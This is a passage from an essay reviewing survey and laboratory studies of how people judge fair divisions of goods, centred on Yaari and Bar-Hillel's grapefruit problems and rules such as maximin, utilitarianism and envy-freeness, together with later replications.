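People may also have been dividing the fruit in proportion to need. At 50 milligrams, Smith needs two fruits to get what Jones gets from one grapefruit, and the popular division gives Smith 16 fruits and Jones 8. At 20 milligrams, Smith needs five, and he gets 20 to Jones's 4. "Share the fruit in proportion to need" therefore describes the popular answers as well as "help the worst-off" does. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992), a follow-up to the 1984 study, reports that most people want to divide in proportion to need and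 give the larger share to the person who extracts less from the goods, but that it is very hard to turn this into a more specific rule without ad hoc adjustments.

### How far will people go for Smith?

The less Smith gets from each fruit, the fewer grapefruit Jones receives under the maximin rule. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected people to object at some point, and gave a third group a problem in which Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. At that rate, giving Jones 2 grapefruit and Smith everything else makes their totals nearly equal, with 200 milligrams for Jones and 200.2 for Smith.

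The table gives the answers to all three problems, with the milligrams for Jones and Smith in brackets. Smith gets all the avocados in every row except the first.

| Division | Smith at 50 mg (163 people) | Smith at 20 mg (146 people) | Smith at 9.1 mg (52 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of each fruit to each man | 8% (600, 600) | 4% (600, 240) | 17% (600, 109) |
| 12 grapefruit to Jones | 2% (1,200, 600) | 3% (1,200, 240) | 12% (1,200, 109) |
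| 9 to Jones | 8% (900, 750) | not listed | not listed |
| 8 to Jones | 82% (800, 800) | 7% (800, 320) | 6% (800, 146) |
| 6 to Jones | 0% (600, 900) | 4% (600, 360) | 27% (600, 164) |
| 4 to Jones | not listed | 82% (400, 400) | not listed |
| 2 to Jones | not listed | not listed | 38% (200, 200) |

At 9.1 milligrams, the maximin division was still the most popular single answer, but 62 per cent of people chose a division that was better for Jones. With only 52 respondents, the 95 per cent margin of error puts support for the maximin division between 25 and 52 per cent, still far below 82 per cent.

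In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) had predicted this sort of resistance. He imagined two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one of them. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, a follower of Rawls must treat the cancer patient, as the less fortunate, while the common-sense choice is to treat the one who will recover. He objected that Rawls's principle gives absolute priority to the worst-off person's interests, however small the benefit to that person and however large the loss to everyone else. Rawls accepted that his principle had such implications. He argued that letting someone go without because others would gain more treats that person as a mere means to the others' good. Harsanyi answered that, if so, giving absolute priority to a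 trivial need treats everyone else as a mere means.

Jones could make the same complaint at 9.1 milligrams. Under the maximin division he gets 400 milligrams less than if the grapefruit were split equally, and Smith gets 36 more. Together they get 400 milligrams out of a possible 1,309, a loss of 69 per cent, compared with 44 per cent at 20 milligrams and 11 per cent at 50. So people accepted a 44 per cent loss for Smith's sake, but many would not accept a loss of 69 per cent.

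Harsanyi's claim that common sense favours utilitarianism had less support, with 2, 3 and 12 per cent of respondents choosing the utilitarian division. His example was a single course of antibiotics, which cannot be divided, and this may have made the utilitarian answer look more natural than it is. When the goods can be divided, most people who depart from the maximin rule still choose a division whose total is well below the maximum.

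Rawls had also warned against putting too much weight on counterexamples, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere. Harsanyi thought this could excuse errors in a theory's details but not in its basic principle, and that the only way to compare two theories is to look at cases where they disagree. The three problems increase the disagreement step by step, which tells us more than a single extreme case would. They show that the maximin rule can fit people's judgements almost perfectly over a range of cases and then fail, even though the kind of problem has not changed. This counts against maximin as a rule for every division problem, whatever its merits for institutions.

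Finding one rule that fits all three sets of answers is harder. The simplest change is to give extra but limited weight to whoever has less. When Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit, moving one from Jones to Smith takes 2 milligrams from Jones for each one Smith gains. The ratio rises to 5 when Smith gets 20 milligrams from each and to 11 when he gets 9.1. A judge who values a milligram for the man with less eight times as much as one for the man with more would therefore equalise the totals in the first two cases but not in the third. There, the judge would have to give Jones all 12 grapefruit, since by this weighting each would do more good with him than with Smith. Only 12 per cent of respondents did that, while more than twice as many gave him six.

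A more gradual compromise doesn't work either. Moulin describes a family of rules that runs from the utilitarian rule at one end to the maximin rule at the other. Apart from those nearest the utilitarian end, they choose the division that minimises

$$\frac{1}{u_J^{\,q}} + \frac{1}{u_S^{\,q}},$$

where $u_J$ and $u_S$ are the two men's totals and a larger $q$ means more concern for whoever has less. At 20 milligrams, a rule of this kind prefers 4 grapefruit for Jones to 6 only if $q$ is above about 6.2. But at 9.1 milligrams any $q$ above about 3.4 is enough to prefer 2 grapefruit for Jones to 6. So every rule in the family that agrees with the majority at 20 milligrams sticks to the maximin division at 9.1, which is the point at which people began to abandon it. The reason is that these rules respond to proportions. Going from 6 grapefruit to the maximin division raises Smith's total by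 11 per cent at 20 milligrams and by 22 per cent at 9.1, so by this measure the case for helping him gets stronger. People seem to have been more impressed by how little 36 milligrams is, or by how much Jones would have to give up.

The list of options may have contributed to the result. When Smith's rate was 9.1 milligrams, the list had nothing between 2 and 6 grapefruit for Jones, so anyone who wanted to give him 3 or 4 had to write that in or pick the nearest listed division. Some of the 27 per cent who chose 6 may have wanted a smaller step away from the maximin rule. Another 17 per cent gave each man six of each fruit, which wastes six avocados on Jones that would have given Smith another 55 milligrams. Perhaps they found the case too awkward and chose the simplest division. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected the maximin rule to lose its remaining support if Smith's rate fell further, and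 thought that bargaining over the strong Pareto set might take its place. That rule gives each man six grapefruit, but people may have reached the same division more simply, by splitting the fruit both men can use and giving the rest to the only one who can use it.

### Envy

Envy-freeness is not one of the nine rules, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not report whether the divisions people chose were envy-free, but this is easy to check. Jones cares only about grapefruit, so he envies Smith whenever Smith has more of them. Smith values every fruit equally, so he envies Jones whenever Jones has more fruit in total. If Smith has all the avocados, neither envies the other as long as Jones has at least 6 grapefruit, regardless of Smith's rate.

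When Smith gets 50 milligrams from each fruit, the favourite division is envy-free. Jones values his own 8 grapefruit at 800 milligrams and Smith's bundle at 400, and Smith values his own 16 fruits at 800 and Jones's bundle at 400. All five divisions on the list were envy-free, so this result is no evidence that people care about envy.

At 20 milligrams, 82 per cent of people chose the only listed division that produces envy. Jones gets 400 milligrams from his 4 grapefruit but would get 800 from the 8 in Smith's bundle, so he would rather swap. Smith would not, because he gets 400 from his own bundle and would get only 80 from Jones's. The division isn't proportional either, because Jones gets a third of the 1,200 milligrams he could get from the whole shipment, and a proportional division would give him at least half.

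So most people were willing to leave Jones envious, in Foley's sense, to give Smith as much vitamin as Jones. They could defend this by saying that Jones has nothing to complain about, since Smith has more fruit because his body needs more of it, and he is no healthier as a result. The envy test leaves this out because it depends only on whether Jones would prefer Smith's fruit to his own.

It is less clear that people considered Jones's envy and dismissed it. The answer sheet showed that the two men would get equal amounts of vitamin from their own shares, but not how much each would get from the other's. People would have had to work out for themselves, in five minutes, that Jones could have had 800 milligrams from Smith's share. Printing those amounts too might produce a different answer.

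The answers at 9.1 milligrams leave some room for this possibility. The maximin division was again the only one on the list that left anyone envious, and most people rejected it. This time Jones's share was worth 200 milligrams to him, and Smith's would have been worth 1,000. The 27 per cent who gave Jones 6 grapefruit chose the division that does the most for Smith without making Jones envious. But if that was their reason, it is odd that only 4 per cent chose the same division at 20 milligrams, where it had the same property.

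## Does it matter whether the difference is a need, a taste or a belief?

Most people gave Smith more fruit when his body made less use of it. They may have been responding only to the numbers, in which case they should also give more to anyone else who gets less out of each fruit. Or they may have cared that the numbers measured his health. Yaari and Bar-Hillel distinguished between these explanations by keeping the numbers the same and changing what they measured.

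### Tastes

In the new problem, Jones likes grapefruit and will buy any number of them at up to 1 dollar a pound, but he detests avocados. Smith likes the two fruits equally and will buy either at up to 50 cents a pound. They are in the same income-tax bracket, which roughly rules out Smith paying less only because he is poorer. If each fruit counts as a pound, a grapefruit is worth 100 cents to Jones and any fruit is worth 50 to Smith. These are the old numbers with cents in place of milligrams, so all nine rules give the same divisions as before.

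Yaari and Bar-Hillel also gave another group a version in which Smith will pay at most 20 cents. The table compares both versions with the matching vitamin problems. Smith gets all the avocados in every row except the first.

| Division | Vitamin, Smith at 50 mg (163 people) | Taste, Smith at 50 cents (122 people) | Vitamin, Smith at 20 mg (146 people) | Taste, Smith at 20 cents (102 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
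| Six of each fruit to each man | 8% | 9% | 4% | 12% |
| 12 grapefruit to Jones | 2% | 35% | 3% | 47% |
| 9 to Jones | 8% | 24% | not listed | not listed |
| 8 to Jones | 82% | 28% | 7% | 28% |
| 6 to Jones | 0% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| 4 to Jones | not listed | not listed | 82% | 6% |

At 50 cents, the division that equalises the two men's totals lost two-thirds of its support, and the utilitarian division, which almost nobody had chosen before, became the most popular. The contrast is sharper at 20 cents. When Smith absorbed the vitamin badly, 82 per cent of respondents cut Jones's share to 4 grapefruit to keep the men equal, but only 6 per cent did so when Smith just liked fruit less.

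It is harder to say whether people took fruit away from Smith because he enjoyed it less. Support for giving Jones all the grapefruit rose from 35 to 47 per cent, but the second list left out the option of giving him 9, which a quarter of the first group had chosen. People who would have wanted that option had to choose something else. The proportion who gave Jones at least 8 grapefruit fell from 87 to 75 per cent. Bar-Hillel reports in the follow-up study that the pattern for needs reverses for pleasure, with the larger share going to whoever gets more from the goods.

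The 4-grapefruit division is again the only one on the list that leaves anybody envious in Foley's sense. So 94 per cent of people chose an envy-free division when the fruit was for pleasure, and 18 per cent did when it was for health. People may object to envy unless someone's need outweighs it. Or they may see no reason to equalise pleasure, and so avoid this division without thinking about envy.

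Welfarism holds that the justice of a division depends only on the utilities it gives people. Schokkaert, in *Mr. Fairmind Is Post-Welfarist*, points out that a strict welfarist should choose the same division in the vitamin problem and the taste problem, because the source of each man's welfare does not matter.

A welfarist can answer that the utilities are not really the same. The price Smith will pay for fruit shows how much he likes it compared with other things he could buy, and someone who pays little may be content. The taste problem does not show which man is worse off in life, so a follower of the maximin rule has no particular reason to help Smith. This seems a good defence of the maximin rule, and a utilitarian can say something similar about adding up prices. The defence is weaker for the bargaining formulas. They give the same division whatever units measure each man's gains,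 so a mistake in converting cents into well-being cannot explain why people treated the two problems differently.

### Expensive tastes

Philosophers debated much the same question in the early 1980s under the name of expensive tastes. A person has an expensive taste if they need more goods than other people, or costlier ones, to be equally satisfied. If justice required equal satisfaction, someone who is happy only with champagne would have a claim to more money than someone who is happy with beer. Dworkin used this implication to argue that justice requires equal resources instead of equal welfare. In the 20-cent problem, Smith has the expensive taste because it takes five fruits to please him as much as one grapefruit pleases Jones. Almost everyone agreed with Dworkin that Smith should not get extra fruit for that reason.

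The answers are weaker evidence of support for the division Dworkin favoured, the market division from equal budgets. It gives Jones all the grapefruit, but so does the utilitarian rule, so the 35 and 47 per cent who chose this division could have had either reason. The two rules would give different results if the price Smith would pay for each fruit were raised to 1.50 dollars. The market division would stay the same, because Smith would still like both fruits equally, but the utilitarian rule would give Smith everything. Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not report such a problem.

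Only 2 per cent chose the market division in the vitamin problem, but Dworkin's full theory does not recommend that division. Miller explains in *Needs-Based Justice* that Dworkin counts bodily capacities among a person's resources, and bases compensation for a poor capacity on the insurance people would have bought before they knew whether they would have that capacity. Jones and Smith might well have insured against a poor metabolism, and Smith could then claim extra fruit. Under a theory of this kind, Smith can be compensated for his metabolism but not for his lukewarm taste for fruit, which is roughly what respondents did.

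Philosophers disagree about why tastes should not earn compensation. As Schokkaert explains in the lecture *Responsibility and causality*, Rawls and Dworkin hold people responsible for their preferences even if they never chose them, while Richard Arneson, Gerald Cohen and John Roemer hold people responsible only for what they control. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, defends the first position with the example of religion. Most people don't choose the religion they grow up in, and some religions are a heavy burden. But believers think their religion is right, and an offer of compensation would treat it as bad luck. Under the second position, it matters whether people choose expensive tastes. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, observes that such a choice looks irrational at first sight, so it may be rarer than the debate suggests.

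Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not tell respondents how Jones came to detest avocados, so their results can't be used to decide between these positions. A later study by Schokkaert and Kurt Devooght comes closer. They asked Belgian students to divide 500 units of public money among four lung cancer patients whose treatment cost at least 150 each. Two patients had a genetic defect that added 50. Two had chosen a very expensive doctor, which added 150. One patient had both extra costs and one had neither.

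Compensating fully for the defect and not at all for the expensive doctor means giving 150 to each patient with the defect and 100 to each of the others. The two who chose the expensive doctor then pay 200 each themselves, and the other two pay 50 each. Although this division takes some working out, 56 per cent of the students chose it. Another 16 per cent also gave nothing extra for the expensive doctor but did not fully compensate for the defect. When Schokkaert and Devooght asked about income, with low innate intelligence in place of the defect and hard work in place of the doctor, only 15 per cent chose the matching division. Schokkaert suggests that people disagree about whether intelligence calls for compensation, and that they may have been thinking of incentives or real income taxes.

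Patients plainly control their choice of doctor, but people control few of their tastes. In *Responsibility-sensitive fair compensation in different cultures*, which used questionnaires in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia, Schokkaert and Devooght (1999) found that control did seem to affect what respondents held people responsible for. But people may give little thought to what led to a choice. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) asked Americans how much money workers deserved for their effort when unequal circumstances had discouraged some of them from working hard. The respondents rewarded effort identically whatever the circumstances. If people judge tastes the same way, they would refuse to compensate someone for a taste acted on freely, even if it came from an upbringing the person did not choose.

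Disapproval may also play a part. Schokkaert describes a study in which Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia to allot 100 hearts among 200 patients, half of whom had an unhealthy lifestyle. Telling some jurors that the lifestyle had not caused the disease made no difference to their answers, so they were not holding it against these patients that they had brought the disease on themselves. Disapproval is unlikely to explain answers to the fruit problem, though, since people have little reason to disapprove of a man for being indifferent to grapefruit.

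### Beliefs

In another version, both men again want the vitamin, but nobody knows how much of it the fruits contain. Jones believes a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado none. Smith believes every fruit has 50. The numbers are the same as in the original problem.

One argument for ignoring the beliefs is that the fruits contain the same vitamins whether Jones or Smith eats them. The two men therefore don't differ in any way that affects how much they will actually benefit, and equals should get equal shares. Each should have six of each fruit, whatever the true vitamin content is.

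The objection is that neither man wants that division. If Jones took 9 grapefruit and Smith took the rest of the fruit, Jones would expect 900 milligrams instead of 600, and Smith 750 instead of 600. Someone would have to stop them from exchanging fruit, which Yaari and Bar-Hillel call coercion. They also reply that, by Jones's beliefs, the exchange would cut Smith's vitamin from 600 milligrams to 300, since Smith would have only 3 grapefruit and avocados that Jones thinks contain none. By Smith's beliefs, it would cut Jones's from 600 to 450. If both are moral agents, both will refuse the exchange without being forced.

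Yaari and Bar-Hillel themselves acknowledged that this reply is paternalistic, since it expects Jones to protect Smith from beliefs that only Jones thinks absurd. But the objection it answers is also weaker than it looks. Both men believe that the shipment contains 1,200 milligrams however they divide it, so neither thinks the exchange would increase the total benefit. Each expects to gain at the other's expense, as in a bet. In the original problem, the same exchange really would increase the total amount of vitamin the men absorb, so Pareto optimality is a better reason for it there.

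Of the 145 people who received this problem, 34 per cent gave each man six of each fruit, compared with 8 or 9 per cent in the original problem and the matching taste problem. Another 51 per cent gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had evidence, partly from respondents' comments, that people chose this division because each man would believe he was getting 800 milligrams, the highest equal amount. This equality is strange because each man also believes he has twice as much as the other. Jones believes that Smith's bundle contains 400 milligrams, and Smith believes the same of Jones's.

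The answer sheet may have encouraged this by listing how much vitamin each man would believe he was getting. People who saw 800 next to 800 may have looked no further. Baron (1993), in *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, writes as a utilitarian about informal ways of thinking that lead people to decisions at odds with their own goals. Equalising whatever numbers are on the page looks like an example. But the economists had several weeks to consider the same problem, and more than half of them chose the same division. They too explained it as the highest equal amount of vitamin, although economists learn to distrust this kind of comparison.

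Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote a problem about money to test the role of beliefs without the issue of coercion. Jacob leaves his estate to his sons Reuben and Simeon and asks his friend Laban to decide how to split it. Laban finds out that the estate is worth 1,000 dollars, but Reuben is convinced that it is worth 1,200 and Simeon that it is worth 800. The brothers are not on speaking terms, so neither will learn what the other got. If Laban ignores their beliefs, he gives each brother 500. If he gives Reuben 600 and Simeon 400, each believes that he got exactly half. No exchange can make both brothers better off, so Laban does not have to prevent one.

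With 500 each, Reuben would conclude that his brother had got 700 and would envy him. With 600 and 400, neither brother would envy the other, but only because both are wrong. Of the 62 people who answered, 52 per cent chose equal shares and 48 per cent chose the 600–400 division, which would look equal to the brothers. With so few respondents, the true share favouring equal shares could be anywhere from about 40 to 64 per cent.

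More people ignored beliefs here than in the fruit problem, but the two problems differ in more than coercion. Laban knows that both brothers are mistaken, while nobody knows the truth about the fruit. The respondents were also different, and seem to have come from the lecture audiences, who were older than the applicants and mostly had graduate training in economics. Surprisingly, nearly half of them were still willing to give one brother 200 dollars more than the other to accommodate the brothers' mistaken beliefs.

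### Can a rule apply only to needs?

A defender of the maximin rule could accept all of this and restrict the rule to needs, leaving tastes and beliefs to other principles. Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubted that anyone could separate needs from tastes and beliefs. They borrowed Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, a requirement that could be a need, a taste or a matter of productivity. They also showed how easily a belief can be mistaken for a taste. Suppose that Jones and Smith would each pay 1 cent for a milligram of the vitamin. Given their beliefs about how much of it each fruit contains, Jones will pay 1 dollar for a grapefruit and nothing for an avocado, and Smith will pay 50 cents for either. Anyone who knows only what they will pay cannot tell this problem from the one about tastes.

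The distinction between needs and preferences can still be useful even though these cases blur it. Miller takes the 1984 results as evidence that ordinary people distinguish the two, and cites a 2007 study by Matania and Yaniv in which participants allocated educational resources differently for a basic subject, such as mathematics, than for an optional one, such as theatre. People can agree that mathematics is a need and theatre is not, even if they are unsure about the sculptor.

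The more serious trouble for the restricted rule comes from Yaari and Bar-Hillel's last problem, because it is also about needs. The shipment is still 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, but there are now two vitamins. Each grapefruit has 100 milligrams of vitamin F, and each avocado has 100 milligrams of vitamin G. Jones needs F, and his body uses up half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F. Smith needs only G. With $x$ grapefruit and $y$ avocados, the amounts that do them good are

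$$\text{Jones: } \min(100x,\ 200y) \qquad\qquad \text{Smith: } 100y.$$

Smith has no use for grapefruit, so Jones may as well have them all, and the men compete only for the avocados. Each avocado that goes to Jones, up to the sixth, adds 200 milligrams to his total and takes 100 from Smith's. If $u_J$ and $u_S$ are the two totals, the best available divisions satisfy

$$u_S = 1200 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_J, \qquad u_J \le 1200,$$

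and this is also true of the original problem, where each grapefruit adds 100 to Jones's total and takes 50 from Smith's. The two problems offer exactly the same pairs of totals. A rule that looks only at totals must therefore pick the same pair in both.

| Milligrams for Jones and Smith | Original problem (163 people) | Two vitamins (110 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 8% | 2% |
| 600 and 900 | 0% | 23% |
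| 800 and 800 | 82% | 37% |
| 900 and 750 | 8% | not listed |
| 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 38% |

Yaari and Bar-Hillel mistakenly left the fourth division off the second list. It would have given Jones 4½ avocados and Smith 7½. Some people who chose other divisions might have preferred it, so the 38 per cent may be too high. But adding an option would normally draw people away from the equal division, so the mistake is unlikely to explain the fall from 82 to 37 per cent.

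The most popular answer makes sense if people were thinking about avocados. Giving each man six equally splits the only fruit both can use, although Jones ends up with twice Smith's total. Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not try to explain the difference. They concluded that rules which work only with utilities are likely to be inadequate, and they included all their rules except the market in that group. The market division doesn't account for the difference either, since it gives 1,200 and 600 in both problems.

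By their own definition, however, bargaining over the strong Pareto set depends on more than utilities, because its starting point depends on which fruits are useless to the other man. In the original problem Smith starts with the avocados, but here Jones starts with the grapefruit, which give him nothing without avocados, so both men start at zero. Nash's formula then gives 1,200 and 600, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives 800 and 800. These are the two most popular answers, but nobody chose what the same rule prescribes in the original problem.

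A welfarist can again say that Yaari and Bar-Hillel measured the utilities wrongly, and here the complaint is stronger than in the taste problem. The original problem compares milligrams of one vitamin, but the new one compares Jones's vitamin F with Smith's vitamin G, and there is no reason to think that a milligram of each does the same amount of good. Respondents who saw this had no common unit to equalise, and may have fallen back on dividing the avocados. That weakens the evidence against the maximin and utilitarian rules, which need a common unit. It does not weaken the evidence against the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula from a starting point of zero, because that rule gives each man two-thirds of the most he could get, whatever the units, and its division still lost more than half its support.

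Laboratory evidence on bargaining supports the same conclusion. Navarro and Veszteg (2025), in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, varied how the utilities in a bargaining problem related to observable things such as money. Moving only the zero point of the utility scale left agreements much the same, but changing its units did not. Theories based on abstract utilities fitted best when each bargainer's information was private, which is also when bargainers are least able to compare what they are getting.

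Scanlon was replying to Roemer, who had also discussed rules that use no information except utilities. Roemer proved that under certain axioms such a rule has to equalise welfare, even if its supporters set out to equalise resources. He concluded that a theory of justice must take account of the "names" of goods, meaning which goods they are. Scanlon agreed, and argued that "preference" is itself a name, but a weak one. On his view, someone who wants a larger share has to say which interest is at stake, and why it matters to other people as well. Smith can do this when his health depends on the fruit, but not when he would just like some. This explains the difference between the vitamin and taste problems fairly well, but not the two-vitamin problem, where both men can still appeal to their health.

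## Do the answers hold up with other people, other wordings and real money?

The answers about Jones and Smith came from people who read an invented problem and marked one of the listed divisions, with no real fruit to divide. Yaari and Bar-Hillel admitted in an appendix that they had no evidence that the same people would divide real goods in the same way, but they could check whether other people gave similar answers.

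Lecture audiences in Israel and the United States usually answered much as the exam respondents did, and so did the economists who answered the original problem. The results therefore probably don't depend on the exam setting or on the respondents being young Israelis. This isn't a strong check, though, because people who attend a lecture on distributive justice have probably thought about the subject more than most, and the article gives the audiences' figures only for the problem of Jacob's estate.

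Yaari and Bar-Hillel also thought that a gap between answers and behaviour would not matter much. Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, quotes their later defence that actual behaviour is "inevitably contaminated by political, strategic, and other considerations". Someone who keeps a wallet they found may agree that they ought to have returned it, and a theory of justice is about what they ought to have done. The defence works only if hypothetical answers express what people think is just, and not whatever comes to mind when nothing depends on the answer.

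### Sharing in proportion

In the follow-up to the 1984 study, Bar-Hillel and Yaari tested a rule that the American sociologist George Homans had stated in 1961. Suppose that one person ranks higher than another on some relevant trait. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ measure the trait and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two shares, a division is just when

$$\frac{P_1}{P_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_2}.$$

For example, if Smith needs twice as many grapefruit as Jones and there are 12, Smith should get 8 and Jones 4. The problems involved one or two kinds of goods and two recipients who differed in at most one way. Smith might need more grapefruit than Jones, enjoy them more, or think them less nutritious.

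Most people followed the rule for needs, but only a minority did so for beliefs. In questions about tastes, the larger share went to whoever enjoyed the fruit more.

Homans's formula can fit the answers about both needs and tastes, but only because it leaves open how to measure the trait. If Smith gets half as much vitamin from a grapefruit as Jones, and the trait is the amount of fruit each man needs for the same benefit, the formula gives Smith 8 grapefruit. If Smith instead gets half as much pleasure from a grapefruit, and the trait is that pleasure, the formula gives him 4. Someone who had not seen the answers could not have known to measure the trait in opposite ways for needs and tastes. Since real cases often mix the two, Bar-Hillel and Yaari concluded that it is hard to predict which division people will think just.

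### Fifteen years in one classroom

Gaertner, an economist at the University of Osnabrück in Germany, wrote in 2011 that he knew of no researcher who had put the original grapefruit problems to people at other places and times, and no direct replication seems to have appeared since. The 82 per cent figure therefore comes from young Israelis around 1980, and the only support for it elsewhere comes from the original researchers' own checks. Other researchers have tested the same theories with new problems instead.

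In five different years between 1989 and 2003, Gaertner gave two problems to a total of 418 economics and business students at Osnabrück. In one, a small society can use a sum of money either to help a disabled person learn basic skills, so that she depends less on others, or to give an intelligent child a good education. Later versions add a second, third and fourth child whom the same money could also educate. Students are told that the disabled person will be worse off than the children whatever the society does.

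Gaertner based the problem on an axiom that economists use to derive the maximin rule. Under this axiom, if a choice affects only two people, and one is worse off than the other whichever option society takes, society should take the option that is better for the worse-off person. The maximin rule extends this to any number of people, so it favours the disabled person in every version. A utilitarian may reasonably switch to the children at some point, because each extra child adds to the benefit of educating them.

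The other problem concerns a country that has just got rid of a dictatorship. A group of banks offers it a large loan, on condition that employees have no right to strike and no free choice of occupation. Without the loan the country recovers more slowly, but workers get their rights back. In the first version, only large firms gain from the loan. Later versions add small businesses, civil servants and pensioners. The workers are always the worst off.

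| Year (students) | For the disabled person, against one child | For her in all four versions | For workers' rights, against large firms | For workers' rights in all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 (65) | 92% | 72% | 83% | 74% |
| 1990 (93) | 90% | 58% | 78% | 55% |
| 1993 (81) | 88% | 49% | 80% | 59% |
| 2002 (80) | 88% | 40% | 74% | 53% |
| 2003 (99) | 86% | 32% | 71% | 36% |

In 1989 nearly three-quarters of the students supported the disabled person however many children would have gained, and in 2003 fewer than a third did. But when only one child was competing with her, support for her hardly fell, and the small decline was not statistically significant once Gaertner allowed for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and work experience. The students of 2003 still gave priority to the worst-off person over one better-off person, but they were much more willing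 to give up that priority when more people stood to gain. About 24 per cent of them switched when a second child was added, 23 per cent when a third was, and only 4 per cent when a fourth was.

The grapefruit problems showed that support for the maximin rule drops when Jones loses a great deal so that Smith can be helped. The answers of Gaertner's students show that support can also drop when many people lose something, even if nobody loses very much. The grapefruit problems could not have shown this, because they involve only two people.

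Each student answered all four versions in a row and could see the number of children growing, which may have encouraged switching by suggesting that a sensible person would change their mind somewhere. Yaari and Bar-Hillel avoided this by giving each person a single problem. But the students of 1989 saw the same sequence and mostly didn't switch, so the design can't explain the change over time.

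Gaertner suggests that students had come to care more about education because German universities were short of money and German schools had done poorly in international tests. He suggests that answers about the loan changed because students had a different view of trade unions. A single change, such as a greater concern with economic growth, would be a simpler explanation for both trends, and some students did write that education adds to a country's future wealth. The data can't show which explanation is right. They also come from one university, so the trends may not have occurred in the rest of Germany, let alone in other countries.

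Switching on the loan is also not clear evidence against Rawls, as Gaertner acknowledges. The problem involves a choice between liberties and income, and Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains. He allowed that a poor society might give up some freedom if this eventually let everyone fully enjoy equal liberties. A student who accepted the loan may have hoped for that, although the restrictions in the problem last for the foreseeable future.

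Gaertner also proposes, very cautiously, that the answers of 1989–90 reflect one reflective equilibrium and those of 2002–03 another. That seems to stretch the term, since these students did not revise their views. Their answers show only that opinion was fairly stable within each period. The trend is awkward for theorists who use judgements as evidence, because the maximin rule looks much better on the 1989 answers than on the 2003 ones.

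### Firewood

A group of philosophers and economists in Germany has studied need with larger and more varied samples. *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, by Bauer and Romann, describes an experiment from November 2020 in which 400 German adults, selected to match the population in sex, age and income, divided firewood between two people, A and B. Both were poor and heated their homes with wood. Each had chopped 500 logs, but A usually needed more than B because of a metabolic disease. In half of the cases A had been born with the disease, and in the other half A had brought it on by smoking heavily against a doctor's advice.

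Participants could divide the 1,000 logs however they liked, so the researchers could not steer them towards favoured rules by choosing which divisions to offer.

Participants gave A about 58 per cent of the wood on average. A's share of the total need ranged from 50 to 90 per cent and averaged 70, so dividing the wood in proportion to need would have given A 70 per cent on average. The average division was about two-fifths of the way from an equal split to a proportional one. Participants gave A less when A's smoking had caused the disease, though still more than half. These results match those of an earlier study of 200 people that Bauer and Romann built on.

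Compensation was therefore much weaker than in the grapefruit problems, where 82 per cent of people fully made up for Smith's poor metabolism. The free choice of divisions may have made compromise easier. The average of 58 per cent could also come from a mixture of people who split the wood equally and people who followed need closely. But the most likely reason is that A and B had worked for the wood. An equal split gave each of them exactly what they had chopped, so B could object to losing earned logs, but Jones had not earned the grapefruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had deliberately left prior claims and differences in effort out of their problems, so their results probably apply only to goods that nobody has earned.

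People also gave A a share 3 to 5 percentage points larger when wood was plentiful than when it was scarce. This is odd if they cared mainly about unmet need. When wood was plentiful, A never needed more than 450 logs, and an equal split already provided 500. In the worst shortage, A needed 1,800 and B only 200, so an equal split left A 1,300 short while B had 300 to spare. In most of the shortage cases, every log people gave to A left B colder, so perhaps they found it easier to be generous to A when B would still have more than enough.

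Another study from this group may help to explain why support for the maximin rule fell when Smith absorbed very little of the vitamin. In *Needs as reference points*, Weiss, Bauer and Traub (2017) asked people to rate how just it was for someone to have a given amount of what they needed. The ratings followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply near the amount the person needed and slowly far below it, so a small gain to someone very far from having enough barely raised the rating. People may have felt that the 36 extra milligrams Smith would get under the maximin rule would make no real difference to him. This is only a guess, because the grapefruit problem doesn't specify how much vitamin either man needs.

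### When nothing is at stake

People answering a hypothetical question may answer carelessly, or choose more equal divisions than they really favour because they think the researcher would approve. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested both possibilities with 1,602 American adults in 2022. Each participant saw pairs of workers, with their sex, age, education, parents' education, working hours and monthly earnings, and used a slider to redistribute the earnings within each pair.

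About half of the participants divided money between imaginary people. Hufe and Weishaar told the others that one of the workers was real, and that one randomly chosen participant's decision would set that worker's pay for a month. They had in fact hired someone, whose pay could be anything from 500 to 5,700 dollars. Only about 5 per cent of participants could identify the real worker afterwards, even when offered a 5-dollar prize, so participants had reason to take every decision seriously.

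Real stakes made almost no difference. In the five problems that everyone answered, the average share going to a given worker changed by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The largest change in dollars was in a problem where people with nothing at stake gave one worker about $6,180 more than the other. With a real worker involved, that gap was $264 smaller, which could easily be chance. Hufe and Weishaar also found no reliable difference within any of 14 groups of participants, split by age, sex, education or income.

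They also asked some of the same questions again a week later. The correlation between each person's two sets of answers averaged 0.56, where 1 would mean a perfect match, so individuals were far from consistent. Careless answers scatter across the options, so they can't explain the 1984 result in which 82 per cent of people chose the same division out of five. They could have more effect on the 1984 taste problem in which Smith would pay 50 cents, where the three most popular divisions each got between 24 and 35 per cent.

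Stakes may still matter, because each of the roughly 800 people in the experiment whose decision could affect a real worker had only about one chance in 800 of making the decision that counted. A more certain effect on someone's pay might have changed their answers. The participants were also dividing earnings, which is different from responding to need. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020), in *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, point out that evidence for people's support of need comes mainly from what they say, and much less from what they do. Their laboratory experiment assigned participants different levels of need, but a need assigned by a researcher is very different from hunger or illness.

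### The wording of the question

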